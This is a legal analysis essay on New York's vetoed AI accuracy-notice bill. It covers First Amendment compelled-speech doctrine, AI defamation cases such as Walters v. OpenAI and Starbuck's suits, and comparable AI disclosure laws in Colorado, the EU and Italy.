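The law professor Eric Goldman welcomed the result in *Colorado's Mandatory Social Media "Warning Labels" Are Unconstitutional*. He thought warning children only about risks would not teach them to use social media sensibly, and that they would soon ignore the pop-ups. But he found parts of the judge's reasoning odd and was unsure that the ruling would survive. Colorado's appeal reached the Tenth Circuit on 9 December 2025, according to NetChoice's (2026) complaint against a similar law in Minnesota. The Minnesota law is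 also on hold because the state agreed not to enforce it while a judge considers the challenge, according to Hoggard (2026), in *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*.

New York has its own social media warning law, which Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* (2025) reported. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court intervenes, and it applies to platforms with features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and algorithmic feeds. These platforms must tell users that social media may benefit some young people but that "excessive use may be associated with significant mental health harms".

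Users cannot skip the warning. It must fill at least a quarter of the screen for at least ten seconds when it first appears each day. After three hours of use, and every hour after that, it must fill at least three quarters of the screen for at least 30 seconds. These figures come from *New York Will Force Unskippable Warnings On Social Media* by Frieth (2026), a critic of the law. Adults will also see the warning unless the platform has "reasonably determined" that they are over 17, and Frieth writes that the attorney general has not yet issued rules on how to do that.

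NetChoice sued New York over the law on Friday 13 November 2026. It had brought a similar case against California the month before. NetChoice argues that the warning forces its members to convey the state's "preferred message" (Stempel, *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*). Paul Taske, who directs NetChoice's litigation, says New York may publish its own views on social media but may not make private websites repeat them (Legal Reader, *Google, Meta Take New York to Court Over Social Media "Warning Labels"*).

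The differences between New York's law and Colorado's could help either side. New York's warning is more careful, since it mentions benefits and says only that harm "may be associated" with excessive use, and platforms do not have to form an opinion about the research. But platforms cannot choose the wording, and the warning interrupts adults as well as children. Stempel describes the text as a warning from the US Surgeon General, while Frieth objects that it is not attributed to the state. Naming the source could matter, because users are less likely to mistake a warning for the platform's own view if it names an official.

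In its complaint, NetChoice contrasts these warnings with a "static warning on a product label", which does not keep interrupting people or block what they came to read. The accuracy notice could have been a single static line, so this part of the argument would have been much weaker against it.

The suit came one week before Hochul vetoed the accuracy bill, probably on the day the bill reached her. It may have made her lawyers more reluctant to defend another required notice, but news reports on the suit and the veto do not connect them, and CCIA had already raised the First Amendment with her in August. She had also approved a required warning despite legal risk before, when she signed the social media law six weeks after a judge blocked Colorado's version.

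## Whether the accuracy notice would have survived in court

New York would probably have defeated a lawsuit against the whole accuracy bill, though the makers of some creative tools might have won exemptions. This is a prediction from similar cases, because the veto means no court will rule on the bill. Opponents would most likely have sued in federal court in New York, so the Second Circuit's rulings matter most.

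### The case for the state

The state would have asked for the lenient Zauderer test. Under the Second Circuit's *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026), that test covers only statements about the speaker's own goods or services, so it does not cover the names and addresses of delivery apps' customers.

The court had earlier refused to apply the test to a Connecticut law under which an insurer's claims administrator could recommend its own glass-repair shop only if it also mentioned a rival shop. But it had upheld a Vermont rule that required makers of lamps containing mercury to label them with disposal information. The accuracy notice is much more like the lamp label because it describes the product it appears on.

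The notice is also literally true of any current system that answers factual questions. Because "may" is such a weak claim, the notice would be almost as safe in court as the pricing notice that Judge Rakoff upheld. Opponents could reply that it still misleads, for example by suggesting that a carefully tested bank chatbot is as unreliable as any other. But Rakoff knew of no Second Circuit precedent that denies the lenient test to true but misleading statements, according to the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). The bill also left companies free to add an explanation.

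Hardly anyone disputes that AI models make mistakes, though people disagree about how often particular models are wrong and how to regulate AI. OpenAI already tells users that ChatGPT "can make mistakes", which is at least as strong as the statement the bill required. A company that says this voluntarily would struggle to persuade a judge that it is a disputed opinion. Voluntary notices also help the bill's opponents a little, because they make a legal requirement look less necessary.

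The state could easily have defended the bill's purpose. In a separate opinion in the delivery case, Judge Michael Park objected that the city had compelled speech merely to favor restaurants over the apps. He contrasted that purpose with preventing deception and protecting health or safety, which have long justified required disclosures. The accuracy bill was meant to keep consumers from believing false answers, and it did not favor one industry over another.

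### Does the science have to be beyond dispute?

CCIA told Hochul that courts have allowed required warnings "only in cases when the science is absolute and incontrovertible", such as warnings on cigarettes. That overstates what the Zauderer test demands. The original case concerned a lawyer's failure to mention court costs and involved no science. In 2025 the Second Circuit also upheld a New York rule requiring employers' handbooks to mention the state's workplace antidiscrimination protections.

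Scientific disagreement does not always invalidate a required warning either. In the Berkeley phone case, the Ninth Circuit upheld the notice even though it acknowledged a dispute over the dangers of radiation. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the ordinance did not make shops take sides in a heated political controversy.

CCIA's claim has some basis. The rulings against cancer warnings for glyphosate and acrylamide show that a warning can fail in court when scientists disagree about whether a product causes harm. CCIA cited a commentary by Clay Calvert on social media warning labels, where the disagreement is also about harm to health. The accuracy notice is not about health, and it would have a strong case even under CCIA's own standard, because anyone can document a chatbot's errors and the developers admit them.

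### Free tools and internal tools

The Zauderer test applies only to commercial speech, so opponents could question whether the notice concerns a commercial transaction. A church that offers a free chatbot to answer questions about scripture, for example, could cite a December 2025 Second Circuit ruling on nonprofit, faith-based groups that promote "abortion pill reversal", described in *"Abortion pill reversal" proponents engaged in noncommercial speech* (2025). The appeals court found that the groups' statements were probably not commercial, and the trial court had seen no allegation that the groups profited from them.

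This argument would be much weaker for OpenAI or Google, whose free chatbots attract customers to paid services. X also offers free basic accounts, but Judge Cronan treated reports on X's rules as commercial speech.

An employer's internal chatbot has no customers, but the state could compare its notice to the one in employee handbooks, which the Second Circuit treated as information about the terms of employment. The comparison is good for a chatbot that answers questions about vacation policy, because its answers describe the terms of employment, but much weaker for a tool that drafts advertising copy.

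### What "inaccurate" means for a dragon

Opponents' best argument would have concerned art and fiction, as Hochul's did. If a tool draws only imaginary creatures, its pictures can't be accurate or inaccurate, so a notice that they "may be inaccurate" is hard to call purely factual. The Business Council argued that the notice might even mislead people in such cases.

The state could reply that most image generators can also draw maps and real people, and that the notice describes the whole system instead of one picture. It could also argue that a picture is inaccurate if it does not match the request, such as a dragon with two heads when the user asked for three. That argument is weaker because it stretches "inaccurate" beyond the bill's purpose, which was to warn people about false information.

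Opponents could also have called the bill unconstitutionally vague because it did not define "inaccurate". That argument is weaker, since a company would have needed to know only what to display, and the bill did not classify anything that users wrote. New York's Hateful Conduct Law, which requires social networks to disclose how they will respond to reports of hateful posts, raised a more serious vagueness problem. *Volokh v. James*, by FIRE, a free-speech organization that represents the law's challengers, describes a trial court's concern that unclear words in that law, such as "vilify" and "humiliate", could discourage people from speaking.

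The notice would have inconvenienced artists only slightly. The bill required it on the "system's user interface", so it would not have appeared in a novelist's manuscript if she copied a chapter out of a chatbot. But compelled-speech law is not only about inconvenience. A museum could reasonably object if the state ordered it to hang even a small sign saying "these paintings may be inaccurate".

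### Is AI output speech, and whose?

The museum comparison assumes that AI output is protected speech, as paintings are. Courts have not settled whether it is. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, about Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with AI characters, including some drawn from fiction. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic that filed a brief in the case, she alleged that flaws in the product's design had exposed him to sexual content and contributed to his death.

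The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in central Florida let most of them proceed. In a passage quoted in midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, she wrote that the defendants had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She was therefore "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

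Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if they reflect a human intention to communicate. They cited a case in which an appeals court doubted that a talking cat named Blackie had free-speech rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced.

A chatbot's output can involve people's rights even if the software has none. Developers make choices that shape its responses, users write the prompts, and readers have an interest in receiving the answers. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that if the output were unprotected, the government would have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. That concern is sound,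 because a law forbidding chatbots to criticize the governor would surely violate someone's rights, even if judges disagreed about whose.

Conway's ruling came early in the case, and she could have revisited the question after seeing evidence. In a commentary, the free-market think tank AEI (2025) called the ruling mistaken and warned that it could deter the development of AI tools. A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, so FIRE urged the courts to allow an immediate appeal.

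The case ended before an appeals court could decide the matter. In *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, Nolan (2026) reported an agreement "in principle" to settle several suits. The judge then dismissed Garcia's suit, according to Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026). AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* still lists the status of chatbot output as an open question.

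A New York judge has since been more willing to protect what software produces. RealPage, which sells software that analyzes rental data and recommends rents to landlords, challenged New York's law on such tools. The attorney general argued that the law regulated anticompetitive conduct and did not affect protected speech, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026). Judge Caproni disagreed in September 2026, treating the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them.

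*RealPage v. James* does not directly contradict *Garcia*, because a company that sells advice about rents is easier to identify as a speaker than whoever is behind a fictional character's improvised line. The ruling may also change. Eslinger (2026) reported in *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* that Caproni found the company only "marginally" likely to win. Monterose (2026) reported in *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* that the state asked her on 14 October to withdraw the order, and that RealPage had opposed the request by the end of the month.

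The dispute over whether AI output is protected speech has limited bearing on the accuracy bill. The notice would have been a company's own statement, so the bill would have compelled speech whether or not a chatbot's answers count as speech. Opponents would lose their argument that the notice burdens creative work if courts held that AI output is unprotected. Even if courts held that it is protected, the state could still defend the notice under the usual tests for required disclosures.

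### If the state had to produce evidence

A judge who considered the notice commercial but not purely factual would apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state could lose. In the delivery case, New York City argued that restaurants' need for customer data was "self-evident" and a matter of "common sense". The Second Circuit wanted evidence that the law's reach was proportionate to its purpose, and the city had none.

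New York would have had some evidence for the accuracy notice, but not much. Chatbots' errors are well documented, but most experiments on general warnings found little or no effect. The state's best evidence would have been Vicente and Matute's experiment, which used a much more prominent warning than the bill required.

The state would also have had to explain why it did not choose a narrower rule. The Second Circuit noted that the delivery companies had proposed a less burdensome version while the city's bill was pending. The Business Council had similarly asked the accuracy bill's sponsors to limit the notice to situations with a reasonable risk of harm.

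Opponents could also draw on Caproni's ruling. She found the rent provision probably too broad because it was "undiscerning" about whether software used public or private data, as quoted in Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). Opponents could say the same of a bill that treated tax advice and stories about dragons alike. But the rent law stopped landlords from acting on a recommendation, while the accuracy bill would have added a sentence without changing any output. A single static line is about as light a burden as a disclosure law can impose, and intermediate scrutiny does not require a perfect fit.

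The bill's penalty would have made that burden look heavier, since opponents could argue that companies would repeat the notice before every answer to avoid being fined. High penalties alone do not invalidate a disclosure law. The social media reporting law that Cronan upheld allows $15,000 per violation per day, according to Mondaq's *S.D.N.Y. Upholds New York’s Social Media Content Moderation Disclosure Law*. But that law gives companies 30 days to correct a mistake, and the accuracy bill had no correction period. A court could have counted instances narrowly or reduced an excessive penalty while leaving the notice requirement in force.

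### The same notice on two products

Suppose a freelancer in Buffalo asks a commercial chatbot whether she can deduct her home office, and a designer at a film studio uses an in-house tool to draw a sea monster. Both would see the same notice.

| Question for the court | Tax chatbot | Studio's image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is the notice commercial speech? | Yes, it describes a service offered to the public | Doubtful, since only the studio's staff use the tool |
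| Is it purely factual? | Yes, an answer about tax law can be wrong | Doubtful for an invented creature |
| Does it describe the company's own product? | Yes | The studio's own tool, but not one it offers to customers |
| How does it serve the state's purpose? | The freelancer may check before she files | It hardly does, since nobody takes the monster for fact |
| How heavy is the burden? | One line on the screen | One line on the screen, none in the film |

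The state should win on the tax chatbot under the lenient test and would have a fair chance even under intermediate scrutiny. A wrong answer could cost the freelancer money, and she may have no way to recognize it. The studio would have a good chance of winning. If the judge decided the notice was not commercial speech, the state would face strict scrutiny and almost certainly lose.

The studio would have a weaker case if it used the same tool to make maps for a documentary about the Normandy landings. A misplaced beach would be a factual error, and viewers might believe it. Whether the notice requirement is constitutional can therefore depend on how people use a tool as well as on what kind of tool it is.

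### Striking down all of a law or part of it

A challenger can ask a court to stop the state from enforcing a law against a particular company or product (an as-applied challenge) or to strike down the law for everyone (a facial challenge). Facial challenges are harder to win because the court must consider the law's full range of uses, including many that do not involve the company that sued.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a facial challenge under the First Amendment succeeds only if a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. It sent two cases about social media laws back to the lower courts. Those courts had focused on products such as Facebook's main feed and had not properly considered whether the laws also covered services such as direct messages, or would be valid there.

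Under that rule, a few sympathetic examples would not have been enough to defeat the accuracy bill. It covered ChatGPT, Gemini, shopping assistants and many other products that people ask for facts. The studio could have won its own case, and all of those products would still have needed a notice. Opponents would have had a better chance of defeating the whole law by persuading a judge that the notice was never commercial speech, as the judge in Colorado held about social media warnings, because that flaw would have affected every application.

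Recent New York rulings have also been narrow. The Second Circuit struck down the city's data law only as applied to the delivery companies' main ordering services. Caproni blocked the provision aimed at landlords but left in force a separate ban on helping landlords agree not to compete.

Courts can also save a law by reading it narrowly. The legal blogger Eugene Volokh and the video site Rumble sued over the Hateful Conduct Law, and the trial court blocked it in 2023. In August 2025 the Second Circuit held that the law would survive the Zauderer test if a network could comply without adopting the state's definition of "hateful conduct". It asked New York's highest court whether the law allowed that reading. The state court, divided, ruled in 2026 that it did. Mann and Polster expect that decision to save the law (*In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York’s Hateful Conduct Law*,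 2026).

Judges could have read parts of the accuracy bill in the same way. They could have held that one static notice was enough, or let an image generator's operator warn that its pictures of real people and places may be inaccurate. They could not easily have exempted image generators, because the bill's definition specifically included images.

### What Hochul's wording committed her to

Hochul wrote only that the bill "may present" constitutional challenges, a much easier claim to defend than that it was unconstitutional. Her statement would be true even if a trade group sued and lost, or if a court exempted one studio and upheld the rest of the law.

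The cases support Hochul's narrower concern about artistic work, where the state would have had trouble explaining what the notice was for, but not the stronger claim that the whole bill was unconstitutional. A governor may also want to avoid a lawsuit that the state would probably win. The Hateful Conduct Law was still in litigation in 2026, more than three years after the trial court blocked it.

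## Notices and liability for false statements about people

The accuracy bill would not have given a right to sue to the legislators whom Meta AI falsely accused of harassment. It would have penalized companies only for leaving out a notice, so a company that displayed one would have owed nothing under the bill for a false story. A person who is falsely accused can sue for defamation, but the company can cite its accuracy notice as a defense.

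The details vary by state, but someone suing for defamation generally has to prove four things.

| Element | What the person must show | How an accuracy notice could matter |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | A reasonable reader would take the words as a factual claim about the person | The company can argue that a reader who saw the notice would not |
| Publication | Someone else received the statement | Normally not at all, though Google has argued that it does |
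| Fault | The company was at least careless | The company can cite the notice as evidence of care |
| Damage | The statement caused harm, such as lost business or distress | Fewer readers may have believed the statement |

How much fault a person has to prove depends on who they are. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove "actual malice", and courts later extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any ill will. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, private individuals who can prove actual injury usually need to show only negligence. New York often requires them to meet a stricter standard, "gross irresponsibility", if the statement concerned a matter of public interest.

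### The Georgia ruling for OpenAI

The best-known ruling on accuracy notices came from a Georgia trial court in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers guns, used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. When he gave it a link to the document instead, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. After he tried several more times, it generated a summary saying the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit was actually about a state attorney general's treatment of the foundation.

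Riehl found within 90 minutes that the story was false. Walters sued OpenAI anyway, and on 19 May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) describes the court's reasoning on whether the output could be read as fact, whether OpenAI was at fault, and whether Walters suffered damage.

The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of the notices. ChatGPT's screen warned that it might produce inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI's terms of use contained a similar warning. But Riehl also had reasons for doubt that most readers would lack. He had just seen ChatGPT's message that it could not open the document, already knew about the lawsuit, and had previously received what the court called "flat-out fictional responses" from ChatGPT.

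Walters also failed to prove that OpenAI was negligent. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. The court counted the company's warnings as further evidence of care. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was itself negligent, but the court rejected this because it would make a company liable for every error, however careful it had been. Even proof of negligence would not have been enough, because Walters was a public figure and needed to prove actual malice.

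Walters admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a person can recover punitive damages.

The notices therefore helped OpenAI on fact and fault but not on damage. Walters would have lost without them because the grounds were independent, as Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Some accounts give the notices more weight. Milo and Wheeler (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI defames?*, describe the one below the prompt bar as seemingly the key to the decision, and Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* treats the warnings as the reason the output was not defamatory. That reading leaves out how much the court relied on Riehl's own knowledge.

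Goldman, the law professor who criticized Colorado's social media warnings, thought the defamation claim was too weak to show much about how stronger ones would fare. He wrote in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that if notices alone defeated liability, such suits would be pointless. AEI welcomed the ruling because it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' flaws, though a company can warn of flaws without fixing them.

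### Why a warning may not be enough

Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" He argued that libel law would look very different if disclaimers were a complete defense (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*).

Eugene Volokh, who challenged New York's Hateful Conduct Law, had made a fuller version of this argument in *Large Libel Models*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. A newspaper cannot escape liability by printing a front-page notice that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information. People who repeat a damaging rumor can be liable even if they call it a rumor and say they do not believe it. There are narrow exceptions, such as warning a friend about a possible danger.

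Volokh accepted that labeling a text as fiction may prevent liability, because fiction makes no factual claim. But AI companies promote their chatbots as generally reliable and admit only that the chatbots sometimes make mistakes. A notice also cannot serve as a contract waiving the right to sue, because users who accept a chatbot's terms may give up some of their own rights but not those of the person they ask about.

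Volokh's argument is more convincing than a broad reading of *Walters*. The Georgia result makes sense for a reader who already had good reason to distrust the answer, but it would be harder to justify for someone who looks up a local contractor or a candidate and knows nothing else about them. Experiments suggest that accuracy notices seldom change what real readers believe, but a judge could still give weight to one because the legal question is what a reasonable reader would think.

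A Munich court rejected a similar argument in May 2026, when it held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to fraud. Google argued that users could check the sources. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the court answered that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them all. Google announced an appeal but then settled.

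A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September. Google's AI had wrongly attributed criminal proceedings against a former professor to a local doctor. The doctor had sent Google a detailed explanation, but the company had declined to act. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the answers, though Google can still challenge the order (Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*). In June, a Berlin court had instead treated the summaries as a new format for search results, not as Google's own statements. That was a trademark case about an accurate summary, so it is a weaker guide to cases about false accusations. None of these rulings binds an American court.

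### When the company already knows

A notice is least useful to a company that knows about a particular falsehood and lets its chatbot keep repeating it. Volokh set out a theory of liability for such companies in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A company is unlikely to know beforehand that its chatbot will invent a conviction for a particular person. Once that person complains and the company can easily confirm that the conviction doesn't exist, it should take reasonable steps to block the claim. If it does nothing, it acts with knowledge or reckless disregard of the falsehood, which is what a public figure has to prove.

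Volokh compared this to the liability of a bookstore, which can begin once the store learns that a book it sells contains libel. A reporter who ignores evidence that a story is false is in a similar position. The filter would not have to be perfect. A perfect one would be hard to build, because a chatbot can word the same accusation in many ways and a crude filter would also block true statements. Volokh was concerned mainly with quotations and charges that appear in no source, and he did not think a company should have to investigate every disputed news report.

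Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises companies that disclaimers alone are not enough and that courts will probably treat a failure to act after a complaint as evidence of reckless disregard.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has brought two suits that rely on earlier complaints. In August 2024 he discovered that Meta AI was falsely linking him to the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He sued Meta on 29 April 2025, alleging that the falsehoods had continued for nine months after he first asked the company to stop them. Starbuck said that Meta had "blacklisted" his name, but that this did not solve the problem because users could still ask the chatbot about news stories that named him (Fortune). According to Milo and Wheeler, the text responses eventually stopped mentioning him, but Meta's voice feature produced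 new falsehoods, including that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct.

Meta settled in August 2025 and hired Starbuck to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, as *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reported. Meta executive Joel Kaplan also apologized publicly. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether Meta's accuracy notice would have protected the company.

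Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October, seeking $15 million. His complaint lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and a shooting. He had first complained publicly to Google in December 2023 about its earlier chatbot, Bard, and two of his letters reached its legal department before any of the 22 outputs appeared. Google replied that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone who was misled, according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*.

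On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Google had argued that its warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the outputs and undercut the claim of actual malice. The judge would not decide either point yet, because she had no evidence of the warnings' wording or prominence, or of which users had seen them.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams found it of little help at this stage. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides gathered evidence, whereas she had to assume that Starbuck's factual allegations were true. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. Unlike Walters, Starbuck alleged that he had alerted Google before the outputs appeared and that it had done nothing.

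The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence but does not show that he will win. He alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted that this was possible, as the rules required, but a chatbot's account of its own usage is poor evidence and could easily be another hallucination. Starbuck will probably also have to identify the two people he says asked him about the accusations. He will then need to prove that the people at Google responsible for the outputs knew they were false or recklessly ignored the risk.

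### Private people and businesses

A private person or small company may have a better chance of winning than a celebrity, since it usually has to prove less fault. Wolf River, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over an AI-generated search answer that falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River can show a financial loss that Walters could not, by pointing to contracts that customers ended, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). The blog adds that people tend to trust AI answers more when they appear in search engines and other familiar products. A warning may therefore do less to make readers doubt those answers.

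Other suits concern exaggeration rather than pure invention. US securities regulators accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered crypto tokens. A court found against him on registration but did not decide the fraud allegations, and he settled without admitting them. He then sued Google and X, alleging that AI outputs included a false claim that a court had ruled he committed fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counts these as the eighth and ninth American suits of this kind. A general notice would do little to help readers spot such an error, because most of the surrounding details are true.

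For many people, a lawsuit is too slow and expensive to be a practical remedy. They may not know about the false statement, since it appears in someone else's private chat. Those who find out may care most about getting it corrected. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, brought a claim against OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely reported that he had gone to prison for bribery in a case where he was the whistleblower. Milo and Wheeler report that the matter ended in early 2024 after ChatGPT's outputs were corrected.

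### How the bill could have affected these claims

A3411-B did not specify whether displaying the notice would be a defense to a defamation claim. A court would have had to decide, and would probably have treated compliance as relevant but not conclusive. The notice would have helped companies most in arguing that a reasonable reader would not take an accusation as fact. It would have helped less in arguing that they were not at fault, because displaying a legally required notice is weak evidence that a company is careful.

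The bill could also have helped some people who sued over defamation by a chatbot. If the company had left out the required notice, they could have cited the violation as evidence of carelessness. This would have mattered mainly in suits against smaller companies and holdouts such as Grok.

The legislators in the Meta AI episode would have had a hard case with or without the bill. As public officials, they would have needed to prove actual malice, and Meta said it already warned users. The known readers were a tipster and reporters testing the chatbot, so they had as much reason for doubt as Riehl did. The legislators' best evidence would have been any similar stories Meta AI generated about them after City & State and the attorney general alerted the company.

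Gonzalez, the accuracy bill's Senate sponsor, also proposed a bill to make chatbot operators liable for harmful misinformation. It lapsed at the end of 2024, and she reintroduced it in 2025, but the Legislature did not pass it that year. Liability would give companies a stronger reason than a notice does to reduce errors. But a company that had to pay for every harmful mistake, however careful it was, might be unable to offer a general-purpose chatbot, which was the Georgia court's concern. Liability would help people in the legislators' position only if they could sue over what a chatbot generated for someone else.

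## Narrower disclosure laws and a second attempt

New York already has several laws that require notice about AI, all signed by Hochul. Each covers a particular practice, such as using a customer's personal data to set a price, whereas A3411-B would have covered a whole technology. If legislators try again, they could reuse wording from these laws that the governor has already accepted.

### New York's other AI notices

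| Law | When a business must give notice | Wording | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy bill (vetoed) | It owns, licenses or operates a generative AI system | The company's own | None | $1,000 per user for each instance |
| Pricing notice | It sets a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data | An exact sentence in the law | Insurers, many financial firms, some subscriber discounts | $1,000 per violation, after a warning letter |
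| Synthetic performer notice | It knows that its advertisement contains a computer-made performer | The advertiser's own | Ads for films, games and similar works; audio ads | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| Companion notice | A user starts or continues a conversation with an AI companion | The operator's own | Customer-service and many work tools | $15,000 per day |

The pricing law has the most detailed exceptions. The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025) shows that it exempts insurers, and also banks and other financial firms to the extent that federal privacy law covers them. The American Fintech Council wanted A3411-B to make a similar allowance for its members. The pricing law also excludes location data that taxi and ride-hailing companies use only to calculate a fare from distance and time. But a court needs no proof that anyone was harmed to order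 a business to stop violating the law, and the Business Council criticized the same feature in the accuracy bill.

The advertising law covers synthetic performers, which are computer-made figures that look like human actors but not like any identifiable actor. Under the text that the New York State Legislature passed, an advertiser who knows that an ad contains such a figure must disclose it conspicuously. The text explicitly exempts ads for "expressive works", such as films, television programs and video games, if they use the performer in the same way as the work does. A studio can therefore put an AI-generated extra from its film into the trailer without a notice. Newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that only carry an ad are not responsible for it.

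In other respects, the advertising law has many of the same weaknesses as A3411-B. It does not define "conspicuously", name an enforcer or give advertisers time to correct a mistake. It also contains the definition of generative AI that the Business Council criticized, with the word "self-supervised". The definition causes fewer problems there because the law also covers performers made with any other "software algorithm".

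The companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's summary for the law firm Fenwick, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It requires a notice that users are not communicating with a human, whereas the notice in A3411-B concerned accuracy. A user may know that a companion is a machine and still believe what it tells them about a medicine.

On 9 May 2025 Gonzalez, the accuracy bill's Senate sponsor, announced in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* that the budget contained provisions from two of her bills, one of them S934. But the two provisions she listed were the reminder that an AI companion is not human and a procedure for directing suicidal users to crisis services, neither of which is an accuracy notice. She may have meant only that the budget adopted the general idea of a notice on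 a chatbot's screen. The Senate passed an amended S934 a month later, which it would have had little reason to do if the budget had already enacted the bill's main requirement.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

The Business Council had asked the sponsors to copy an exception from Colorado's 2024 AI law. That law required companies to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person. The rule never took effect, because legislators delayed the law until 30 June 2026 and replaced it in May with a lighter one. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) lists the old disclosure duties among the repealed sections.

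Colorado's replacement law, which applies from 1 January 2027, requires a notice when software materially influences an important decision about a person, such as whether to hire or insure them. The law excludes language systems that only provide information, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A bank that uses AI to help decide on a loan must tell the applicant, but the law requires no notice for a chatbot that only explains how loans work.

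Colorado has since adopted a separate rule for chatbots, which also takes effect in January 2027. It covers services that are open to the public and "primarily" simulate human conversation, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). Operators must tell users that the service is AI, and the summary lists no exception for cases where this is obvious. A fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) describes a stricter duty toward minors, to whom operators must disclose this "persistently, repetitively, or responsively".

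The same act forbids operators to state that a chatbot's output is equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers. This ban is easier to defend than a mandatory warning about chatbot errors, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. But it leaves companies that make no such claims free to omit a warning.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act resembles Colorado's original rule. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. People who publish deepfakes must also disclose that AI generated or altered the content. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they must still disclose this but can do so in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. New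 York's advertising law, by contrast, exempts many ads for art altogether. Companies that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An exception for obvious cases makes sense when the notice only tells people that they are talking to a machine. But nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT knows that it is AI, so the exception the Business Council proposed would have removed the accuracy notice from most of the products that worried the sponsors.

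### Italy's accuracy notices

At least one regulator has obtained notices about accuracy itself. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated whether three chatbot companies warned users clearly enough about hallucinations: DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and the Turkish operator of NOVA AI, an app that gives access to other companies' models. After the companies agreed to display permanent notices in Italian below their chat windows, the authority closed the cases without finding that any had broken the law.

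DeepSeek had previously told users only that its replies were "for reference only", with no Italian translation, according to *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* by the advertising lawyers' network GALA. The new banner tells people to verify the answers because they may be inaccurate. DeepSeek also agreed to show another warning in conversations when people ask about sensitive subjects such as law, medicine or money.

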